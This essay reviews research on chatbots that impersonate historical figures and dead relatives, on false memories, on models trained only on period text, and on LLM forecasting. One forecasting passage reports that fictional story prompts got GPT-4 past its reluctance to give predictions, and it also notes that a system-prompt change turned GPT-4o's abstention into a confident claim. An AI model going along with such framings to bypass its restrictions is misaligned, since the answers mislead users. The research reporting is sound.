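Visitors ask about inner states partly out of curiosity and partly because some products suggest it. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons, lets pupils talk to historical figures through its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Dickson, in *Using AI for Conversations*, recommends ten questions for these conversations. One is "What were your motivations behind your most significant achievements?" Others ask how the person's upbringing shaped their approach to success, which moments defined their life, and what legacy they hope to leave. None of the ten asks for a date or asks how anyone knows the answer.

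Some of these questions have answers in the historical record. Many politicians and inventors wrote about their motives, and a good reply could draw on those writings, with the usual caution about people's explanations of themselves. But Dickson promises "first-hand accounts" and, in the same sentence, calls them the figures' "inferred thoughts". Only the person who had a thought can give a first-hand account of it, and anyone else who infers it ought to say what the inference is based on.

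Museums have taken up the idea too. In July 2026 Orfanidou, in *Μπορεί ένας πίνακας να μιλήσει;* ("Can a painting speak?"), reported on a pilot at the Harvard Art Museums, which worked with Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. To make art more accessible, the museums invite visitors to talk to Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV, as portrayed by François Boucher in about 1750. Visitors will presumably ask her many questions about the king, and some of the answers will concern feelings for which there is little or no evidence.

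The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York chose a narrower subject for its talking figures. Since 6 July 2026, visitors have been able to question four medieval sculptures, including Mary Magdalene and Saint Augustine. According to *How The Metropolitan Museum of Art Designed a Conversation*, by the supplier Ask Mona, every answer comes from material that the curators prepared and approved. The suggested questions are about the kind of wood, the object in a figure's hand and the missing gilding. A curator can check what the figures say about wood and gilding. The risk that a chatbot will invent an inner state depends a good deal on what the product encourages people to ask.

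### Whether a persona asserts anything

SchoolAI defends its historical figures partly by saying that teachers will "ensure that students understand these chatbots are a role-play". This argument has some merit, because an actor who plays Himmler asserts nothing about him, and playwrights have given historical people invented thoughts for centuries without deceiving anyone. If pupils know just as well that a program is playing a part, then the regret it expresses as Himmler is bad writing rather than a false claim about him.

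Philosophers have defended chatbots of dead relatives in a similar way. In *Communing with the dead online*, Krueger and Osler (2022) argue that people who use such chatbots adopt a "fictionalist stance", treating the exchange as make-believe. They use this to answer the worry that mourners will replace the dead with software, which is different from the worry that users will form false beliefs. Someone can treat a conversation as make-believe throughout and still come away thinking that their grandfather disliked the sea, just as readers pick up beliefs about Napoleon from novels.

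The usual reply to the role-play defence is that the setting gives the words authority. A theatre doesn't promise first-hand accounts or present a play as educational because its dialogue is accurate. When SchoolAI asked history teachers how they used the figures, the teachers said that the figures engaged students and were "mostly accurate", but wished that they included direct citations. People expect citations from a source of information, not from an actor, so the teachers were using the personas to teach facts at least some of the time.

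Pupils talking to an Anne Frank chatbot have to take some lines as true and others as invention. If everything it says is pretence, then so is its account of her death at Bergen-Belsen, which the teacher wants them to believe. With a play, somebody could ask the author which lines are true. Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, told Popular Science that ChatGPT "blackboxes its sources", and a developer who has written a one-page prompt will usually not know where a given line came from either. This objection mostly doesn't apply to openly fictional uses, from which nobody expects to learn what the real person thought.

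Both sides assume something about what users believe. The defence holds only if users know they are talking to a simulation and so don't mistake its inventions for facts. Researchers have studied this mainly among mourners who talk to simulations of people they knew.

### What users come away believing

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had each spent at least a month using a chatbot that played someone who had died. Twenty had lost a parent or grandparent, and one, aged 17, talked to a celebrity she had admired. Most had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and had supplied the person's habits and memories themselves.

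Nobody in the study seems to have mistaken the software for a real person. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and the chatbot seemed to forgive her. She told the interviewers that she knew it was not real but that it made her feel better anyway. Errors tended to remind people that they were using software. These findings support the role-play defence, but some users also protected the illusion. A man whose simulated uncle forgot things treated this fault in the program as part of the character, reasoning that forgetting was normal at that age.

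Another woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She could not remember this. Had she forgotten it, she wondered, "or did the agent invent it?" She knew she was talking to an agent, but that did not tell her whether to believe the story, because a simulation built from her own memories could also say true things. Her grandmother could no longer confirm it. Her case does not fit the role-play defence's assumption that users who recognize the pretence also know what to do with each line.

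Li and Lan conclude that new memories from the chatbot blur with authentic ones. The scarf is their clearest example, but it shows doubt more than false belief, since the woman suspected it was invented and said so. They did not check users' memories against photographs or relatives' accounts, which was not their aim. They also recruited online, so their participants may have been unusually open to the technology. Users also reshaped some memories themselves. One woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to "become like that".

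Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has proposed an explanation for cases like the scarf. Ward's *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (3 November 2026) defines mnemonic distortion as a harm in which a simulation's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of our memory of them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarizes and quotes her argument. A simulation may echo something the dead woman wrote, extrapolate from her views, or make something up, all in the same voice. Ward calls this boundary conflation. It is like reading a biography of an author you know well, with invented passages added. You recognize much of the book as correct, so you accept the parts that are new to you.

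One objection is that memory works like this anyway. We all rebuild the past when we recall it, and a brother's version of a family holiday can replace our own. Ward grants this and claims only that simulations carry a distinctive risk because of how they distort memory. That claim has some merit, because we know that a brother's story is his and how far to trust him, whereas the simulation mentioned the scarf in the grandmother's own manner, as if she were the witness.

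Ward also considers users who say they want closeness, not information. They get information anyway, because the program has to produce new sentences. Unlike someone looking at a photograph, a user who asks a simulated father about today's news ends up with a belief about what their father would have thought. Ward thinks the risk of distortion depends on design and that distortion is not inevitable.

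An obvious alternative is to use the third person, so that the program talks about a grandmother instead of speaking as her. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*. Sixteen people chatted with a first-person and a third-person version of somebody they had lost, spending about twenty minutes with each. GPT-4 wrote the replies from a short description the participant had supplied, and a researcher lightly edited them before passing them on.

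Having the chatbot speak in the third person made less difference than the researchers had expected. Several participants started calling the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as somebody speaking about their relative. One explained that she didn't see the chatbot as a person "but I still say 'you.'" Nobody treated the first-person version as a mere narrator. Some participants did value the distance of the third person, and one woman preferred it because it felt less like impersonation.

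Participants also cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's simulated stepfather had the right background but used a greeting the real man would never have used, and the participant could not get back into the conversation. Another participant liked a third-person description of her grandmother, which said she "might have" spoken of somebody with a slight shake of the head and a softness in her voice. The model had no record of any such gesture, though its "might have" read like a careful biographer's hedge. The participant accepted the description because it seemed true to character.

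Manning and colleagues studied one session per person and did not test what anyone believed afterwards. Experiments outside grief have done so. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped slight misinformation into its conversations with people, who formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones. In another experiment, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Those interviewed by a language model immediately formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group. In both experiments, the researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose, and the chatbot did not take on a persona. The results show that a conversation with a chatbot can change what people remember, but not how much a persona, or a notice that it is a persona, strengthens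 or weakens that effect.

A simple, direct test for historical figures would be to have one class talk to a simulated Himmler and another read the Posen speech, then ask both a week later whether Himmler was sorry and how they know. None of the studies described here did anything like this, so this section has to rely on the evidence from mourners, which applies imperfectly. Pupils have no memories of Anne Frank for a chatbot to distort, and they can compare the chatbot with her published diary, while most mourners have no such text.

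The mourners were better protected in one respect, though, because they had known the person being simulated. A woman in the study by Manning and colleagues noticed that, of the Spanish endearments her simulated grandmother used, her real grandmother would have said only "mija". Visitors who talk to a chatbot of Madame de Pompadour have never heard her speak, so they will not notice when a phrase is wrong.

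## Filling gaps in the historical record on purpose

The developer of the Himmler chatbot gave Himmler a conscience unintentionally, but some writers invent things about real people on purpose and tell their readers so. They usually do this for people who are missing from the historical record or insulted in it, and who might otherwise be left out of history. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can help with this if the inventions stay close to the evidence.

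### Two girls aboard the *Recovery*

In 1792 John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, stood trial in England for murdering two captive girls. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one of them for several days. The other, whom the crew called Venus, comes up only in a few lines about whether she was ill. The jury acquitted Kimber on both charges. Saidiya Hartman, an American scholar of slavery, wanted to write that the girls had been friends and that Venus had comforted the other as she died. Hartman explains in *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) that she gave up the idea because the archive could not support it, and admits that she had wanted to console herself.

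In the essay, Saidiya Hartman calls her method critical fabulation. The writer rearranges the events in the surviving documents and retells them from other points of view to imagine what might have happened or what someone might have said. The method also requires restraint, which Hartman defines as "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". In the interview *Saidiya Hartman in Conversation with Rhea Dillon*, she describes trying to "narrate and withhold at the same time".

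Hartman justifies invention by arguing that the documents are themselves partial. We have no autobiography by a woman who survived the Atlantic crossing as a captive, so a historian who only repeats the record repeats what captains and merchants wrote. That is a good reason to distrust the record, but it doesn't make any particular invention true. Hartman accepts this and writes that no reading of the archive can bring the girl back.

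### A missing sentence in a life

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea for language models in *Critical Confabulation*. They tested whether a model could suggest what is missing from a poorly documented life. To score the suggestions, they needed to know what belonged in each gap, so they created the gaps themselves.

The researchers started with the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s onwards, many of which never circulated widely. A model that had already learned these texts could answer from memory, so they searched the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish that data, for every sentence in the archive. They discarded each document with 100 or more matches and also removed folktales and stories. From the rest, they picked 156 people whose names were rare in both the archive and the training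 data.

OpenAI's o3 model then turned the documents about each person into a timeline, typically of six events, with one sentence for each. Three people checked 30 of the timelines and found 98.3% of the event summaries correct, although a third of the timelines lacked some of the person's most significant events. The researchers hid one event at a time, gave a model its date and the rest of the timeline, and asked for the missing sentence.

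One of the 156 was Tyrone Guyton, a 14-year-old from West Oakland, California. His timeline includes these entries:

- *1 November 1973*: Three white policemen shoot Guyton in the back and kill him near his home.
- *1974*: The policemen continue to escape indictment, which outrages the community.
- *3 May 1979*: The Black Panther Party starts a campaign to recall the district attorney, citing his refusal to prosecute.

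If the researchers hide the middle entry, a model given a killing in 1973 and a campaign against the prosecutor in 1979 can infer that nobody had put the policemen on trial in between. Sui and colleagues print three models' answers for Guyton. Two contain the claim that a grand jury refused to indict the officers, and the third contains the claim that the Black Panther Party organized a rally in Oakland to demand justice.

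A separate program scores each answer by converting it and the hidden sentence into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, which represent the story in each. It then computes their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), multiplied here by 100, so that 100 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 73.13. The researchers chose that cut-off because it agreed best with one person's judgements of which pairs of sentences were similar. The three answers about Guyton all passed, with scores of 83.87, 77.0 and 74.05.

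But a grand jury's decision and a street rally are different events, and one missing sentence is unlikely to have recorded both. The person judging similarity had instructions to ignore whether an event had really happened, so a pass means only that an answer resembles the hidden sentence in outline. If there was no such rally, the sentence about it is fabricated even though it passed.

### What the scores can show about a mind

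Sui and colleagues tested 18 models with a plain instruction and with six additions to it, most of which encouraged invention. One addition stated that the model did "not always have to be fully factual". Two others gave it the role of a historian who should "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". In half of the tests, the prompt also included the type of event that was missing.

A chat version of GPT-5 did best, getting 51.0% right with the plain instruction and 59.7% when the prompt also gave the type of event and told it to act as a storytelling historian. Most models stayed below 50%. The results are more mixed than the researchers' claim that prompts encouraging hallucination "reliably improve" performance. Five of the six additions to the prompt raised GPT-5's score, but five lowered the score of the largest OLMo 2 model.

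The type of event also made a large difference:

| Type of hidden event | Average score across models |
|---|---|
| Role: a job, title or appointment | 44.8% |
| Relational: ties to other people | 41.4% |
| Agentive: something the person did | 37.8% |
| Observational: something the person saw or reported | 36.2% |
| Cognitive: a belief, attitude, intention or change of mind | 24.9% |

Models did worst on the events closest to an inner state, missing about three in four. The researchers suggest that opinions and inner states are harder to reconstruct because surrounding events reveal less about them. A model that knows the police killed a boy and nobody stood trial can infer a good deal about the protests that followed, but much less about what one neighbour came to believe.

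The 24.9% figure probably overstates how well models would do on feelings. The timelines include only beliefs that a document recorded, so the test covers opinions that people voiced and somebody wrote down. It cannot include what Venus felt, because there is no hidden sentence to compare with the answer. We also can't assume that models would do equally well on such gaps, since what people write down tends to differ from what they keep to themselves.

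The results are more encouraging for the use Sui and colleagues have in mind, in which the model suggests several possibilities for a scholar to investigate. A historian can search Oakland newspapers for the suggested rally, and loses only an afternoon if the suggestion is wrong. That kind of check seldom works for private feelings. The test also differs from Hartman's method in an important way, because it rewards a model for filling the gap and she refuses to fill it.

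### Writing as a person of 1914

An invented account can fit the timeline and still give people ideas that nobody had at the time. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether models can avoid this. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

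The estimates for GPT-4o's continuations clustered in the twenty-first century. The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare these estimates with those for real passages. It was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one example of period prose and 0.350 when it was given twenty, so more examples did not help. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on about two thousand period passages, which reduced the divergence to 0.002.

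The dating model mostly picks up style, so the researchers also recruited expert readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which writers often blamed on a fungus, and sunrise on the moon, which one author imagined in rich colours. The models answered questions based on these passages, and three readers judged whether the answers were plausible for the period. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the answers from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. The readers found the task hard and agreed with one another only 79% of the time.

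In a better test, new readers saw four unlabelled answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuning on about two hundred passages, which cost $29.50, produced text that could sometimes fool experts. A pupil or museum visitor would presumably find it harder than the experts did to tell the difference.

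Some of the models' answers included disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". No writer in 1914 would have put it that way, but readers can tell from the phrase that the speaker is a modern program. Realism and openness conflict here, as they did for the Anne Frank chatbot.

### Models trained only on old text

A model can't repeat a modern idea it has never learned, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text alone. Underwood and colleagues tested an early one, GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the style of the period well (a divergence of 0.006), but it was small and often incoherent.

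A much larger model followed in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similar model for Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for classical Chinese.

Later information is hard to keep out of a historical model completely. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the released version can give some details of the Second World War. Such information can get into the training data through modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library catalogues. Post-training adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach talkie to converse, but then had a current Claude model rate its answers, and one version came out of this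 training writing in listicles.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this by building the answers in their training examples almost entirely out of words from old documents. They also tested several period-trained models on 1,744 historical events. Their own model gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie. Even under a looser standard, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. The models therefore leaked little information from after their cutoffs, but their knowledge of earlier events was also rather limited.

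Underwood and colleagues later used their *Chronologic* benchmark to compare talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. On questions that call for a short passage from a particular social viewpoint, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, and the modern model did so 13.6% of the time. Training on period text therefore helps a model recognize how people wrote. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than the period-trained ones. The researchers also warn that a model of texts may not capture the minds of the people who wrote them.

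One reason is that only some people's writing survives. Nearly 98% of Luo and colleagues' training text comes from books in Harvard's library. A model trained on such a collection would learn about slave ships largely from people who had never been captives on one. It might capture a merchant's outlook well but have almost no evidence of Venus's.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the model talkie with the people of its period. Participants could question talkie before predicting its moral verdicts on 12 questions from old opinion surveys. The experiment scored each prediction against talkie's own answer. The score therefore measures how well participants understand talkie, not whether talkie agrees with anyone alive in 1930. The surveys could not have settled that exactly either, because the earliest dates from 1936.

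### The hero of a novel

A museum can avoid making claims about a real person's mind by choosing a character that never had a mind, such as a mannequin. The Workers Museum in Copenhagen has a group of mannequins that represent nineteenth-century strikers, and most visitors walk past them. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) used ChatGPT to give them a voice. A researcher typed in the visitors' questions, and the program read the answers aloud.

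Ten people tried the first version and asked 108 questions, many of them about the strikers' feelings, opinions and daily lives. One persona, Lars, had to say he didn't know anything that was missing from the museum's materials, such as his favourite food. Another, Erik, had no such restriction. Most participants preferred Erik, including two museum employees who had worried about misinformation beforehand.

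For the second version, the researchers based a persona called Mads on the hero of *Pelle the Conqueror*, a novel by the Danish writer Martin Andersen Nexø (Løvlie, 2026, *If These Walls Could Talk*). They based another persona, Jens, on factual articles about the period. Three 14-year-old girls asked the two personas 38 questions. When one girl asked about their childhoods, Jens talked in general terms about poverty and cramped apartments. Mads said that his mother had died when he was little, and that he had worked on farms in Sweden with his father, Lasse, before they left for Denmark. The girl preferred Mads because he seemed more human.

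Anyone can check Mads's story against the novel. Jens was less reliable in this respect because he sometimes talked about his children and family life, which were not in his sources. People ask a persona personal questions whatever it is based on, and a novel at least contains some answers.

Løvlie argues that fiction "allows you to say things that are made up, without lying". If Mads names a favourite dish that the novel never mentions, he says nothing false about a real striker. But visitors come to the museum to learn about real strikers, so the dish should be one that a poor Danish worker could have eaten. Løvlie agrees that sushi would be a mistake. The persona still makes factual claims about the period, which historians can check.

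The approach works only if visitors know they are listening to a fictional character. The name Mads gave no hint of the novel, and the girls could not clearly say how his answers differed from Jens's. The trial had only three participants, but it suggests that people will not recognize fiction unless someone tells them.

### When the label comes off

Even a clear label may not stay with the text. A sign beside the mannequins does not appear in a pupil's notes, and a screenshot may leave out the warning at the top of an app. The *Critical Confabulation* experiment makes this worse, because its plain instruction asks for one sentence "with no additional commentary". The sentence about the Oakland rally looks just like one from a newspaper archive. Sui and colleagues leave to future work a system for tracking where each statement came from.

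It is unclear how often labels disappear in practice, but Gemini Pro put the soldier's line into Setsuko's diary without its attribution. Labels can also fail when they are in plain view. Løvlie recalls a museum project that used a doubtful system for detecting emotions. Many visitors trusted the system's reading over their own memory of what they had felt.

One reply is to build the label into the sentence's grammar. Hartman writes that Venus "could have beheld her dying friend", and anyone who copies those words also copies the "could have". But a few lines later, still imagining the scene, she writes that "a sailor caught sight of them and later said they were friends". She then mentions the temptation to "fabricate a witness", so a reader of the whole page understands that there was no such sailor, though someone who read only the sentence about him would take it for testimony.

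A model could also include the evidence for its guess in the same sentence, as in "The 1979 campaign against the prosecutor suggests that nobody had put the officers on trial." Someone copying the claim would be less likely to leave out this evidence than a separate warning. But a person or another model summarizing the text might still keep the claim about the officers and cut the evidence.

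## Predicting events that have not happened

A historian can search old newspapers for the rally that a model said took place in Oakland. Anyone can check a prediction about next month once the month is over, which makes pending events much easier to study than inner states. But a chatbot can still describe a pending event as if it were already over.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose knowledge cutoff OpenAI gives as October 2023, replied that there was no public record of such a meeting. The researchers then added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, and asked again. The model mentioned "a planned meeting", then stated in the next sentence that the two presidents "met on November 15, 2023" in San Francisco.

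The presidents did meet that day, long before the researchers asked about it. The meeting was in the future only relative to the model's training data, which supposedly stopped in October. The researchers can't tell where the date came from. Some text from November may have got into the training data, or the model may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and 15 November was a likely date. If it guessed, it reported a planned meeting as one that had happened, and it would presumably have produced the same sentence if one of the presidents had cancelled. The reader gets a date and a city whether the model guessed or not. It also took little to replace the model's abstention with an assertion.

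### How well people and chatbots judge their own predictions

A flat statement about the future leaves out how sure the speaker is. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a model that gives an event a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. It therefore makes sense to ask a model for its confidence too, and to test whether that confidence is reliable.

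*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) asked people and chatbots to make predictions and rate their confidence in them. In the first study, 502 Americans predicted the winners of professional football games over ten weeks of the 2023–24 season, about fifty people each week. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did the same task once a week. Both the people and the chatbots saw the teams' records and earlier results, picked a winner for each game, and rated their confidence in each pick from 50% (a toss-up) to 100%. They then estimated how many of their picks would be right.

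The second study took place on 9 March 2024, the day before the Academy Awards, and covered nine award categories with five nominees each. The researchers tested 106 people and ran ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra fifteen times each. They gave the people and the models the same facts about the films, such as review scores and box office revenue.

In both studies, participants estimated their success only once, after making their picks and before anyone knew the results. The researchers used other tasks to compare estimates made before and after a task. In one, 164 people and two chatbots had to say what quick hand-drawn sketches depicted. After five practice sketches with feedback, they estimated how many of the next twenty they would get right, and afterward they estimated how many they had got right.

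| Task | Who | Actually right | Estimate before | Estimate after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | People | 60.6% | not asked | 58.7% |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | not asked | 67.1% |
| | Bard | 56.7% | not asked | 65.7% |
| Academy Awards, out of 9 | People | 3.65 | not asked | 4.29 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | not asked | 5.83 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | not asked | 6.13 |
| Sketches, out of 20 | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
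| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |

On the two real forecasting tasks, the chatbots estimated their own totals fairly well. Bard overestimated how many football picks it would get right, but the typical gap between estimate and result was no larger for either chatbot than for people, and sometimes smaller. The chatbots were much worse at telling their safe picks from their doubtful ones. Cash and colleagues measured this with the probability that a randomly chosen correct pick carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On football, people scored 0.52, ChatGPT 0.55 and Bard 0.60. On the Academy Awards, ChatGPT scored 0.75, while Gemini and people both scored 0.58. Gemini's estimate of its Academy Awards total was perfect on average, but its confidence in any one pick was a weak guide to whether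 that pick was right.

The press picked up the result from the sketch task. People lowered their estimates slightly after doing it, while both chatbots raised theirs. Of every twenty sketches, Gemini recognized fewer than one but then estimated that it had recognized fourteen. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard a task felt, which a chatbot can't do.

This finding is less general than it sounds. The university's news article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, lists football and the Academy Awards among the tasks and reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust afterwards. But neither the people nor the chatbots estimated their scores before making those predictions. In two further tests, on trivia questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku estimated its score more accurately after answering than before, and Claude Sonnet did so in one of them. People improved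 clearly on the sketches, marginally on one trivia test and not at all on the other. The football sample is also tiny, with nine or ten weeks per chatbot, and repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent in the way that fifteen different people are. All of these models are now old.

### Asking for a story set in the future

Cash and colleagues asked their chatbots for predictions directly. *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that compared direct questions with requests for fiction. In mid-2023, Pham and Cunningham tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data was supposed to end in September 2021, on events of 2022. One prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches on television as a presenter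 reads out the same nominees, ending with the announcement of the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt fifty times.

| Award and actual winner | GPT-4 right, asked directly | GPT-4 right, in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

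The first version of the paper claimed in its title that fiction made the model a better forecaster, but a good part of the apparent improvement comes from how often GPT-4 avoids giving a single answer to a direct question. Asked directly about Best Actor, it named one person in only 26 of 100 trials and gave several names or none in the rest. Nineteen of those 26 names (73%) were Will Smith, so the story added less knowledge than the jump from 19% to 97% suggests. "I cannot predict the winner" is a likely reply to a direct question, but it is very unlikely in the story because a presenter who opens the envelope has to read out a name.

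Similarly, Pham and Cunningham's main conjecture is that OpenAI had discouraged outright predictions and that asking for a story got round this. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tried story prompts on another set of questions because people often use fictional scenarios to get models past their restrictions.

Reluctance can't be the whole explanation. For Best Actress, GPT-4 named a single person in about 59 direct trials. It chose Chastain in only 13 of them, fewer than for Kristen Stewart or Olivia Colman, but in the stories it chose her most often. So the story frame also changed which name was most likely, and nobody knows quite why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) tentatively suggests that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. If so, the story prompt produces what a writer would put in such a scene, and writers may prefer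 a favourite or an upset for reasons unrelated to the Academy's voters.

Results were mixed for GPT-3.5, the weaker model. Stories raised its share of right answers from 17% to 80% for Will Smith and from 34% to 73% for Ariana DeBose. But it named Kotsur once in a hundred direct trials and twice in a hundred stories, and 83 of the stories gave the award to J. K. Simmons. Asking for a story makes a model give a definite answer whether or not it has information to support one.

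The economic forecasts show how a single narrated answer can hide uncertainty. Both models refused every time they were asked directly for monthly inflation figures. Pham and Cunningham then asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and recounts the past year's inflation month by month. GPT-4's figures for Powell were on average close to what American consumers had expected inflation to be, and further from what it really was. The results were worse when the scene had an unnamed economics professor giving the same figures to students. For October 2021, only a month past the cutoff, most of the figures in the Powell speeches fell between 2.5% and 6.25%. That range is a fair measure of how uncertain the model's output was, and the researchers could see it because they had a hundred speeches. Someone who asks for one speech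 sees only one figure, which the head of the central bank reports in the past tense.

The results of one prompt variation are hard to reconcile with the idea that stories enable good forecasting. When the researchers added that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that the West was leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas, the inflation predictions became lower and less accurate, although most economists would have raised them.

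It is also unclear how much of this was prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses in a footnote that the training data contained a small amount of material from after September 2021. Will Smith, who won Best Actor at the 2022 Academy Awards, struck the comedian Chris Rock on stage during the ceremony, so even a little text from 2022 could well have included his name. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking for winning lottery numbers, the last four teams in a college basketball tournament and the top films of early 2022, and both models failed. The *CODA* result is also evidence against a leak, because a model that had learned the results should have named the film more than 18 times in a hundred. But Kotsur's hundred out of a hundred is suspicious, because no film critic could have justified that level of certainty six months before the ceremony.

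### How good the best forecasting systems are now

Language models can still forecast well. The best systems built around them now do about as well as the best humans when they are required to give a probability on a question with a set date and a clear test for the answer.

ForecastBench is an ongoing competition that compares AI systems' answers to such questions with those of superforecasters, people chosen for their record of unusually accurate predictions. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest from data series such as share prices. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.076 for superforecasters, 0.096 for the general public and 0.130 for the best model. A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported 0.081 for superforecasters and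 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. The two sets of results used different questions, so scores are best compared within each set, but the gap between superforecasters and the model shrank by more than half, from 0.054 to 0.020.

In July 2026 the organizers of ForecastBench announced that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top-ranked system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.

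The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people as they performed in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells human forecasts. But the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

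A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the spring of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 0.26 or more about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

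de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. He also works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes a little further, writing in November that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

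It is less clear what the market questions measure. ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many people with money or reputation at stake, and an entrant could submit that price as its forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had done worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore owe a lot to the market price. That is a reason to doubt that the systems have much foresight of their own, but it applies to the superforecasters too, and a forecast partly based on the price can still be useful to someone who wants a sensible probability.

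These results also come from questions that ask for a probability. Someone who types "Who will win the election?" into a chatbot has not asked for one and may not get one. The standings show that current systems can give a careful probability, which makes an unqualified answer harder to excuse.

### When the answer leaks into the test

Live contests take months, so many researchers test models on questions whose answers are already known, and try to keep the answers hidden from the models. These tests are called backtests, and Pham and Cunningham's experiment was one. Most of the warnings from Paleka and colleagues are about how backtests can go wrong.

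When researchers test a model on questions about past events, their choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 can include this question in a test because her death in 2022 settled the answer as "no". A "yes" could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that can work out when the test is taking place can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set revealed their answers this way, and at least 10% in another.

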